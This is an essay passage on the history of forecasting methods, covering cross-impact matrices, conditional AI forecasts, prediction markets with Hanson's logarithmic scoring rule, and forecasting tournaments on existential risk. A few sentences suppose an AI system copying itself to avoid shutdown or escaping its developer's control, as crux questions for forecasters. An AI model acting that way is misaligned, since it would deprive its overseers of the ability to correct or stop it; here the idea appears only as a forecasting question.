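Unlike Delphi, the method also gave planners a way to test a policy. An analyst could raise the probability of an event that a government might fund, run the program again and see which other probabilities changed.

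### How a panel contradicts itself

Once experts give conditional forecasts (the probability of one event given that another happens), their answers have to fit together. For any two events A and B,

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

Suppose a panel gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.5, and thinks A would have a probability of 0.7 if B happened. The probability that both happen is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. That leaves 0.05 for A happening without B, so the probability of A if B doesn't happen must be 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. If the panel says 0.3 instead, its answers imply that A's overall probability is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 rather than 0.4, so at least one of them is wrong.

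Even without asking about "not B", an organiser can catch some mistakes, because P(A given B) can't be higher than P(A) ÷ P(B). In this example the limit is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. A panel that said 0.9 would be claiming that A and B happen together 45% of the time, although A happens only 40% of the time. Gordon recommended checking answers against a limit like this and a corresponding lower one, and thought that participants learned a good deal about their own beliefs by resolving the contradictions.

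His check misses other contradictions, including one in his own teaching example about the chemical industry. In that example, sixfold growth in plastics use has a 15% chance, and more government intervention in innovation has a 20% chance. Growth in plastics raises the chance of intervention to 30%, but intervention lowers the chance of growth in plastics to 10%. Gordon tested the 30% against his limits and found no problem. But the chance that both events happen is 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% if calculated from the chance of growth, and 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% if calculated from the chance of intervention. Ordinary conditional probabilities can't behave like this, because if A makes B more likely, B must also make A more likely.

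The numbers still make sense if they describe causes, since more plastic could well provoke regulation, and regulation could hold plastic back. Experts who fill in a cross-impact matrix are probably thinking about causes and about which event comes first. According to Schindler, the later critics Mitchell and Tydeman found that participants were often unsure what the conditional questions meant, and often took them to mean that one event had happened before the other. Selwyn Enzer, who worked on the method at the Institute for the Future, and his colleague Alter concluded that conditional probabilities did not directly apply to causal questions.

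The random order of events caused another problem. In Gordon's example, the experts put the chance of declining returns on conventional research at 20%, or 40% if the government intervened. When he made intervention certain and ran the program, the result was 29%, probably because roughly half the runs determined the outcome for research before reaching intervention and so used the original 20%. The other results of this test also fall about halfway between the original probability and the experts' conditional one. A planner using these results would therefore think that intervention mattered about half as much as the experts had said.

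### Repairs and what they cost

Gordon and Hayward had admitted that their formula was only one possibility. Enzer objected that it could never make an unlikely event much more likely, since it could raise a 20% chance to 36% at most. He replaced it with a rule based on odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 20% chance has odds of 0.25. If another event multiplies those odds by 20, they become 5, or a probability of 83%.

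Enzer also accounted for events that fail to happen, which the 1968 program had left out. If a breakthrough would make a product more likely, its absence should make the product less likely. His program used the equation above to calculate the probability of one event when another fails to happen. If the experts' answers contradicted each other, it changed them by the smallest amount that would make them consistent, but nobody could be sure that the adjusted numbers still represented what the experts believed.

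Murray Turoff preferred to let people correct their own estimates. His program showed each participant the results, and they could revise their estimates until they were satisfied. He also calculated how much of each event's probability seemed to depend on influences missing from the list. Turoff's approach gives more weight to the experts' judgement than Enzer's does, though a person may keep changing the inputs until the results match what they already thought.

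Neither repair reduced the work. A full matrix of n events needs n(n − 1) judgements, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for 40. Gordon wrote that the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Jackson and Lawton, who were also critics, pointed out that classical probability theory fixes half the matrix once the other half is known. That would cut 1,560 judgements to 780, but only if the experts meant ordinary conditional probabilities, which they often didn't.

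Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 1,024 ways, but even a complete, consistent matrix with its initial probabilities contains only 55 independent numbers. It can't show, for example, that two inventions are useless separately but transform an industry together. Norman Dalkey similarly objected that nobody could calculate the likelihood of a whole scenario from pairs of events without some assumption about larger groups.

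Almost three decades after he helped invent cross-impact analysis, Gordon conceded that nobody had proved conditional estimates more accurate than direct ones, though they took more work. He defended the method mainly because it made people think through chains of causes.

Analysts kept using cross-impact analysis, often combined with other methods. Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer (1970) applied it to economics and political science in *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems*. A CIA study used it to examine the future of Rhodesia, and French consultants applied a version of it to air traffic at Paris. Helmer (1977) returned to the idea of a game in *A Cross-Impact Gaming Approach to Global Modeling*, this time to study world problems. Decades later, Turoff was still working on the method, using it with Bañuls to build scenarios in *Scenario construction via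 Delphi and cross-impact analysis* (Bañuls and Turoff, 2011).

Another descendant of cross-impact analysis looks for developments that fit together. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a technique that Weimer-Jehle published in 2006. Analysts judge how strongly each possible state of a system promotes or inhibits the others, then look for combinations that would be stable. The institute uses the technique to study how global crises interact. It suits people who want a few coherent scenarios, but a stable combination isn't necessarily likely.

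### Conditional questions about AI

AI forecasters have returned to the problem that Gordon and Helmer met in 1966. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability whether their own actions would change it. They recommend conditional questions about how AI timelines would shift under different investments or policies. Gordon and Hayward addressed much the same kind of question when they reran their program with a policy added.

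Metaculus already asks such questions in pairs, with users forecasting whether B will happen if A does and whether it will happen if A doesn't. Once the answer to A is known, the site cancels the forecast whose condition was not met, and it scores the other when B's outcome is known. This improves on the matrix, whose entries nobody scored. But because only one forecast in each pair can be scored, nobody can check directly whether forecasters were right about the difference A made.

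Conditional forecasts also don't measure what an event would cause. Suppose forecasters expect more AI accidents if a company pauses training than if it doesn't. They may think a company would pause only after discovering something dangerous. A government that took the difference as the effect of pausing might then discourage pauses that would prevent accidents. Enzer and Alter warned about the same confusion in the 1970s.

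The pairs require only elementary probability, so their resemblance to the old method is weak evidence of borrowing, and independent reinvention is more likely. Instead of filling in a complete matrix, Metaculus reduces the number of judgements needed by asking only about pairs that somebody finds interesting. Forecasts on separate questions can still contradict one another. Combinatorial prediction markets take a more ambitious approach, linking many bets so that their prices stay consistent.

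The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify which pairs of events are worth asking about. It studied conditional trees, which start from one early event and branch according to whether it happens, with a new question on each branch. For the study, it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and asked what events in the coming years would most change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions.

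The institute judged a question by how much its answer should change a forecast. In the earlier example, A has a probability of 0.4, which becomes 0.7 if B happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. B is very informative about A because learning whether B happens moves the forecast by 0.3 either way. If the two conditional probabilities were 0.41 and 0.39, the forecast would move by only 0.01, and there would be little reason to ask about B. Using a more elaborate measure and conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters, the institute found that its questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

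This result depends on the opinions of eight people about an event that nobody can check until 2100. It shows that interviews can find questions that forecasters consider important, but the forecasters may be wrong about which questions matter. The institute describes its trees as simplified Bayesian networks, a tool from statistics and computer science in which each event depends directly on only a few others, so the method could plausibly have come from outside futures studies. The trees need far fewer judgements than a matrix because experts choose the branches, but a full tree also grows quickly. Three successive yes-or-no questions give eight endings, and ten give 1,024.

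### An argument about extinction

The institute used conditional forecasts more directly in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study it ran in 2023. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in the subject, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Over eight weeks they read one another's arguments, talked and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

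Neither group moved much closer to the other's view. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

The institute concluded that the groups disagreed much less about the next few years than about the longer term, and that they had different general outlooks on how the world changes. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

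Twenty-two people chosen for their disagreement can't represent everyone who is or isn't worried about AI. Still, the finding about cruxes gives reason to doubt that events will settle the argument soon. A Delphi organiser would have reported a median for the whole panel, which would have been close to almost nobody's forecast. The institute asked for conditional forecasts, which let it estimate how much of the disagreement evidence from the next few years might remove.

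Adversarial collaboration comes from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman promoted it as a better way to settle scientific disputes than exchanging hostile replies. This separate origin makes reinvention more likely than descent from cross-impact analysis. The participants also connected each crux with one outcome, rather than every event with every other, so n cruxes required about n comparisons.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) came closer to Gordon and Helmer's original ambition. In 2021 its researchers began publishing a map of the assumptions behind arguments about AI catastrophe, such as how quickly AI will improve and whether developers will notice a dangerous system in time. Lines on the map show which assumptions bear on which others. The project built on a smaller map that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019, so its immediate origins are in recent debates about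 AI.

A map like this can save experts a lot of work. If each of 40 yes-or-no events depends directly on at most two others, experts need to give at most four probabilities per event, or 160 in total, compared with 1,560 for a full matrix. These probabilities can't contradict one another if the links never run in a circle, and they can represent two causes that matter only in combination. But MTAIR published its map before it had the expert estimates to fill it in, so there was no forecast to score.

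The saving also depends on leaving out only links that matter little. Gordon warned that a study excludes any influence missing from its list of events. Experts using his matrix at least had to consider every pair of events on the list, while the people who draw a map decide in advance which pairs to leave out.

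## Why did some forecasters turn from panels to markets?

Delphi panellists, researchers who answer surveys about AI, and experts who fill in cross-impact matrices lose nothing when they are badly wrong. Robin Hanson (1990), now an economist at George Mason University, proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science* that people should lose money for such mistakes, through markets in which anyone could bet on disputed scientific and technological claims. He called these markets idea futures. The more general term is prediction market, a market in contracts that pay out if an event happens.

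### Rewards for being right

Hanson thought academia in general rewarded people for being popular and eloquent, whether or not they turned out to be right, because researchers win publications, grants and tenure by impressing other insiders. Someone who was right too early and failed to get tenure gains little from pointing this out later. He also complained that when a scientific question affects public policy, journalists favour researchers who exaggerate, and the public loses sight of what most experts honestly think.

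Betting changes the rewards because people who correctly back an unpopular view win more than those who side with the majority, and people who are wrong lose their stake. Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when most geologists still rejected it. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying at least a 20% chance that he was right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or let his 20% stand as the public estimate.

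The example also shows a difficulty with the idea, which is that bets can take decades to pay off. Geologists did not take Wegener's theory seriously until the 1960s. Hanson suggested that Wegener's children could have sold the bets.

Hanson was not the first to suggest this. *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says the economist Edward Leamer had proposed something similar in 1986, and that Hanson discovered this only after he had begun publishing his own version.

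### What Hanson wrote about Delphi

In his 1990 paper, Hanson cited Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* only as evidence that people tend to conform when they see one another's opinions, and he didn't discuss Delphi as a rival method. He added that people often seem to agree faster than decision theory can justify, which is close to what Dalkey and Brown had called overconvergence.

*Idea Futures*, a later article by Hanson for a futurist magazine, cited the same book as one of a few attempts to invent new institutions for improving ideas. Hanson expected a market's estimate to compare favourably with those of opinion polls and "elite committees".

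Hanson therefore knew about Delphi and saw it as an earlier attempt to solve a similar problem. But two passing citations are weak evidence that prediction markets derive from Delphi, or that he proposed them because it had failed. He took their procedure from futures markets, bookmaking and economic theory, and his main target was peer review.

### From a price to a probability

Hanson explained the mechanism with a bet on the weather. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk because it pays on exactly one of them. If people then trade the rain coupon at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% will value the coupon at $5 and buy it, which pushes the price up.

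People easily misread these prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, a contract on whether the US government would pass a bank bailout traded at $80 out of $100. Graefe and Armstrong noted in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) that a financial journalist took this to mean that 80% of the traders expected a bailout. The price is a probability, and a few traders with a lot of money can move it more than a large number of small traders can.

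Hanson was not very worried about the influence of the rich, because those who bet carelessly would lose their money. This is plausible when bets settle often, but a careless trader could keep the price of a bet on a distant event too high for years before losing anything.

### A market that works with one trader

A person who wants to bet on an obscure question may find nobody to take the other side. Hanson solved this with the market scoring rule, a formula that lets a computer program, called an automated market maker, quote a price and trade with anyone at any time. A sponsor covers the program's losses. *Idea Futures* already included a simple version.

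The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which Hanson developed further in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). Let qᵢ be the number of shares the program has sold in outcome i, each of which pays $1 if that outcome occurs. The program keeps track of

C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)),

where the sum covers all the outcomes and b is a number the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase increases C. The price of outcome i is

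pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) ÷ Σ exp(qⱼ/b),

so the prices always add up to 1.

Suppose there are two outcomes, "yes" and "no", nobody has bought anything and b is 100. Both prices are 50 cents, and C is 100 ln 2, or $69.31. A trader buys 50 shares in "yes". C rises to $97.41, so the trader pays the difference, $28.10 (an average of 56 cents a share), and the price of "yes" rises to 62 cents.

If b were 10, the same 50 shares would push the price above 0.99, so one enthusiast could make the outcome look almost certain. A larger b makes the price harder to move but increases the sponsor's possible loss. If the market opens with equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n, where n is the number of outcomes. For two outcomes, that is $69.31 when b is 100 and $6.93 when b is 10.

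The trader's profit explains why this is also a scoring rule. If "yes" happens, the shares pay $50 and the profit is about $21.90. This equals

b ln(new price ÷ old price).

If "no" happens, the same formula, using the two prices of "no", gives a loss of $28.10. The program therefore pays traders who improve on the previous forecast and charges those who make it worse. Traders who care only about their expected winnings do best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

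Hanson (2003) pointed out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that such a rule scores an individual's forecast when only one person takes part and becomes a market when many do.

### Linked bets

Hanson also wanted people to be able to bet on how one event would affect another. Suppose a trader thinks A has more than a 70% chance of happening if B does, and pays 70 cents for a bet on A that counts only if B happens. If B doesn't happen, the trader gets the 70 cents back. If both happen, the bet pays $1. If only B happens, it pays nothing. Metaculus uses the same principle when it cancels a conditional forecast whose condition was not met.

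A combinatorial prediction market lets people make many conditional bets within one system. It can automatically keep all its probabilities consistent, unlike a panel filling in a cross-impact matrix. Hanson showed that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged. A trader who knows how a drought would affect wheat prices can therefore bet on that effect without changing the market's probability of a drought.

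The difficulty is that a hundred yes-or-no events have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of outcomes. Hanson and others used Bayesian networks to avoid listing them all.

Political opposition ended an early attempt to use these ideas. Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would have let traders bet on political, economic and military events in the Middle East. In July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it as a way of betting on terrorism. They pointed to examples on the project's website, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, before it had opened. John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, resigned soon afterwards.

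Hanson had written in 1990 that a market on how long someone will live could give a trader a reason to kill that person. He thought regulators should restrict bets only in the rare cases where the risk of harm was especially high. His critics could reply that assassination is one of those cases. The Policy Analysis Market was cancelled before anyone traded on it, so we know that the idea was politically unacceptable but not whether the forecasts would have been any good.

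Eight years later, the intelligence agencies' research funder, IARPA, paid for a combinatorial market called DAGGRE. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, compared it with SciCast, a larger successor they were about to launch:

| | DAGGRE | SciCast (as planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Foreign events | Science and technology |
| Opening | September 2011 | About November 2013 |
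| Claims open at a time | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Users per month | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| Payment to users | $3,000 a month, regardless of performance | None |

Each market had only about three users per claim, so it needed an automated market maker. Neither market paid people for being right, although Hanson's original case for markets depended on such payments. He had warned in 1990 that avoiding money "makes the incentives suspect".

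It is uncertain how much using real money improves a prediction market's accuracy. Graefe and Armstrong cite a 2004 study that found play-money markets as accurate as real-money ones on sport, and a 2006 study that found real-money markets better on other subjects.

DAGGRE showed that a combinatorial market could run for 20 months with ordinary users. We can't tell from its size whether the links between questions made the forecasts more accurate. A fair test would be to give similar traders the same questions with and without the links.

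### Are markets more accurate than panels?

Graefe and Armstrong compared markets directly with Delphi. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and gave each group an hour to answer ten factual questions. In one, students had to estimate the percentage of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
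|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique (discussion between private estimates) | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The overall differences were small enough to be due to chance, but some individual questions showed significant ones. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two questions and never significantly worse. Markets were significantly worse than meetings on three and never significantly better. Only Delphi clearly improved on averaging the estimates people had made privately beforehand. The traders found their method the hardest to use and were the least satisfied with it.

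This was a difficult test for a market. A market should be most useful when traders know different things, but these students probably had similar knowledge. They had also just learned the software and couldn't explain their trades to one another. Even so, the result should not have surprised specialists, because Graefe and Armstrong had asked eight of them, including Hanson, to predict the result before the experiment, and their combined ranking put Delphi first and markets second.

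Graefe and Armstrong had already argued for wider use of Delphi in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007), so they were not neutral. But *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems.

Comparisons with polls are more complicated because they depend on how researchers combine the polls. According to research that Graefe and Armstrong cite, the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the election result than 74% of 964 individual polls in five US presidential elections. This advantage disappeared when other researchers averaged the polls and corrected for their tendency to exaggerate a candidate's lead.

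In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls. Those in polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and received Brier scores. Over two seasons, the participants forecast 261 geopolitical events.

Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the combined probabilities to improve calibration. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long-running questions. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use markets to forecast AGI, although the long-running questions in this experiment lasted months.

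Part of the markets' problem was that they matched buyers with sellers and had no automated market maker. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets using Hanson's logarithmic rule were more accurate than the older kind. The improvement seemed greatest on questions with few traders, as Hanson's theory predicted.

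They also compared the logarithmic markets with team polls and found no significant difference in accuracy. The choice of forecasters mattered much more. In both markets and polls, small groups of forecasters with excellent records outperformed groups of ordinary forecasters about three times as large.

Markets can also miss information that people would give if asked. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues asked traders to state their beliefs as well as trade. Combining the stated beliefs with the market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

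These experiments support Hanson's belief that recording and scoring forecasts is worthwhile, but they don't show that people have to bet. A scored poll also gives people a reason to be right, and it lets them explain their forecasts to one another.

### Betting on AGI

It is now easy to bet on AI. Manifold uses play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and all three have offered contracts on AGI. Several problems make it difficult to interpret their prices as forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

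A contract needs an outcome that somebody can settle. The Cybernews poll found that AI researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, so people would dispute how to settle a contract on whether it had arrived. An exchange could instead offer a contract on whether a particular company will announce that it has achieved AGI. This would be much easier to settle, but the price would partly depend on when the company might find the announcement useful.

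Hanson suggested letting judges declare a question too vague, and expected traders to favour judges with a reputation for fairness. A panel's opinion may still decide the answer, as it does for LEAP's AGI question.

A small market may not be able to afford careful judging, so Hanson proposed an "audit lottery". Suppose a market holds $10, the judge charges $5 and the rules allow at most 10% of the money to be spent on judging. The organiser gambles the $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If the gamble succeeds, 10% of the $50 pays the judge and the contracts are worth more. If it fails, all the traders lose their stakes and no judge is needed. The scheme is ingenious, but most traders would probably dislike losing their money before anyone had considered whether they were right.

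Long waits are a more serious problem. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar due in 20 years is worth only 38 cents today. If the stake earns no interest, even someone certain that AGI will arrive by then should pay no more than 38 cents for a contract that pays $1 in 20 years.

The effect on trading is even worse than this suggests. The person betting on "yes" and the person betting on "no" must together put up $1 now, so that the winner can collect $1 at the end. Suppose their probabilities for "yes" are p and r. If the stakes earn nothing and both people intend to wait, they can both expect to gain only if

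p − r > 1.05ᵗ − 1,

where t is the number of years. For a one-year bet, they must disagree by more than five percentage points. For a ten-year bet, they must disagree by more than 63 points. After a little over 14 years, no disagreement is large enough, because probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points.

Hanson had a good answer to the objection that long-term bets tie up traders' money. A bank could hold the stakes in shares or bonds, so the winner would receive the investment and its earnings. Traders could also sell before the end, just as a 50-year-old can buy a 40-year bond without expecting to keep it until 90. But he accepted that long-term markets would attract less careful research, because little new information arrives each year. A rich trader might also hold the price at the wrong level until others gave up.

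Thin trading adds to these difficulties. Hanson replied that a visible price is useful even with $100 at stake, and that a sponsor can subsidise an automated market maker. The experiments by Atanasov and colleagues support his point about subsidies, but they can't show that a subsidy would make prices accurate on a question that takes decades to settle.

The hardest problem is that AGI could change what money is worth to the winner. Hanson acknowledged that few people would bet on a nuclear war that destroyed most of civilisation, or on technology soon making everyone too rich to care about money. People worried about AI fear something like the first outcome, and optimists hope for something like the second. In both cases, a winning bet would be worth little, so the market price could be well below the probability traders assign to the outcome.

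For example, suppose a trader gives AGI an even chance but thinks a dollar would be worth only half as much to her if it arrived. Ignoring interest, she should pay no more than

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.33,

or 33 cents, although her probability is 50%. If she expected to be dead, she should pay nothing.

Hanson proposed linking such questions to nearer ones that researchers could settle. People could bet on whether an AI system will escape its developer's control by a certain date, and collect their winnings if it did. But somebody would still have to estimate how likely that event was to lead to extinction, and no market can pay a person for getting that estimate right.

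Another solution is to pay the pessimist first, so that he can use the money before the catastrophe he fears. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But repaying double after 13 years is like borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who wanted a loan at that rate might accept the same terms without expecting a catastrophe, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought one was.

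## What did forecasting tournaments add, and what happened when they turned to AI?

Forecasting tournaments keep Hanson's idea that people should gain by being right, but use scores instead of bets. Philip Tetlock, who did more than anyone to establish the method, began by scoring experts who weren't competing.

### Scoring the pundits

In 1984 Tetlock joined a US National Research Council committee studying how to prevent nuclear war. Hardly anyone in American politics predicted the reforms that Mikhail Gorbachev soon introduced, but afterwards liberals and conservatives both explained them with theories they already held. Tetlock decided to collect experts' predictions as probabilities before events happened, so that nobody could reinterpret them later.

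Over about two decades, Philip Tetlock gathered more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. The average expert was roughly as accurate as random guessing, and simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, did better. Specialists had little advantage in their own field over well-informed people from other fields, as Sackman had found in a much patchier set of studies.

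Experts who explained most things with one big idea did badly, especially on long-range questions in their own field, while those who combined many smaller ideas did better. Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so readers never learned which famous commentators had done worst. But unlike Delphi's organisers, he scored each person's answers.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the intelligence funder IARPA started a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast world events, including elections, wars and changes in exchange rates. Most questions resolved within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. IARPA wanted the teams to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year. According to *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner, the Good Judgment Project beat the control group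 by 60% that year and 78% the next, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, say the volunteers beat even the intelligence agency's own analysts. But the project used its best formula for combining forecasts, while the analysts traded in an internal prediction market, so some of the difference may have come from the formula.

The evidence about what helped is stronger because the project randomly assigned many of its volunteers to different conditions. A tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. In the first year, people working in online teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. This was surprising to anyone who accepted Dalkey's case against committees, although these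 teams exchanged written comments and each member still gave a separate forecast.

After each year, the project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70% of them kept that standing the next year, far more than luck would allow. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that their pooled forecasts were also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.146, 25% lower than the 0.195 for regular forecasters. The paper also points out that superforecasters are a tiny part of a group who had volunteered because they liked forecasting, so their results can't show how well most people could learn to do it.

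The project also improved how forecasts were pooled. Suppose two analysts both give a government an even chance of falling. Each then learns a different fact that justifies raising the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the facts are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, which is too low given what the analysts know together.

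The project corrected for this by pushing averages towards 0 or 1. A common formula is

p′ = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the average and *a* is a number above 1. With *a* at 2, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.84, as in the example. But if both analysts had learned the same fact, 70% would have been right and the adjustment would have made them overconfident. The adjustment therefore helped less with superforecaster teams, whose members had already shared most of what they knew.

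Organisers can choose a sensible value of *a* only by trying different values on questions that have resolved. They have no such questions about AGI, so nobody knows whether an average forecast of its arrival is too cautious or already too bold.

### How much of this was Delphi?

| | Delphi | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | A few fixed rounds | Updates at any time until the question closed |
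| Feedback | The group's median and quartiles, sometimes with reasons | Teammates' forecasts and reasons, and each person's own scores |
| Pooling | A median in which everyone counts equally | An average that favours recent forecasts and good forecasters, pushed towards 0 or 1 |
| Questions | Often vague, and decades from an answer | Precise, and mostly answered within a year |
| Individual record | None | A Brier score for every forecaster |

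The first three rows of the table are variations on what Dalkey and Helmer did in the 1950s. The last two are new, and most of the project's gains depended on them. The organisers needed resolved questions to identify the superforecasters, test the tutorial and tune the formula.

Delphi probably had some influence on the tournaments, since psychologists who study group judgement generally know about it, but this similarity doesn't establish that the tournaments descend from it. Their scoring has a documented origin in weather forecasting, where Brier devised his score in 1950, and psychologists were studying calibration by the 1970s. Tetlock traced his interest to the arguments about the Soviet Union. The tournaments look like a new method from the psychology of judgement that reused some of Delphi's parts, whether or not their designers had Delphi in mind.

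### How far ahead can they see?

The IARPA tournament showed that some people can forecast well up to about a year ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, and in 2015 he wrote that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict anything beyond the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

He had older forecasts that could test this. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked experts how likely certain changes were within five, ten and 25 years, and by 2022 the last of these periods had ended. In 2023 Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage, even at short range, in forecasting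 which countries' borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the forecast period lengthened.

This is some of the best evidence that long-range forecasting is possible, since the forecasters gave probabilities and the researchers scored them. It is also a favourable case, because the researchers deliberately chose matters that change slowly, and a nuclear weapons programme takes years and leaves signs a specialist can recognise. Kott's military forecasters had a similar advantage. AI research has moved much faster than borders or nuclear weapons programmes.

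### The extinction tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, tried tournament methods on long-term existential risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They forecast 59 questions, many with several dates or parts. The institute later counted these as 172 questions.

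Shortly before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explained why an ordinary one wouldn't work. Forecasters learn their scores too slowly to improve, and it is hard to find short-term events that reveal much about a distant catastrophe. Also, no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

The organisers therefore paid people for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicts what the other superforecasters and experts will say and earns a better score for coming close.

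In an earlier experiment, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found that forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and that both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive. But the researchers could check the answers to those questions soon afterwards. When the answer is decades away and the whole group is wrong, reciprocal scoring rewards the people who best predict the group's mistake.

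*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. Finally, everyone saw other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own once more.

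The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI, as these medians from Hadshar, also writing with the institute, show:

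| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Different views about when powerful AI would arrive explain only part of this gap. In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%, still a sixfold difference. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement was probably about how dangerous the world is in general. The institute reached much the same view in its later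 adversarial collaboration on AI.

The two groups agreed more in their practical advice than in their forecasts. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why nobody budged

Delphi panels usually converged after seeing only a median and a few reasons. The tournament participants argued for months and were offered money for persuading one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

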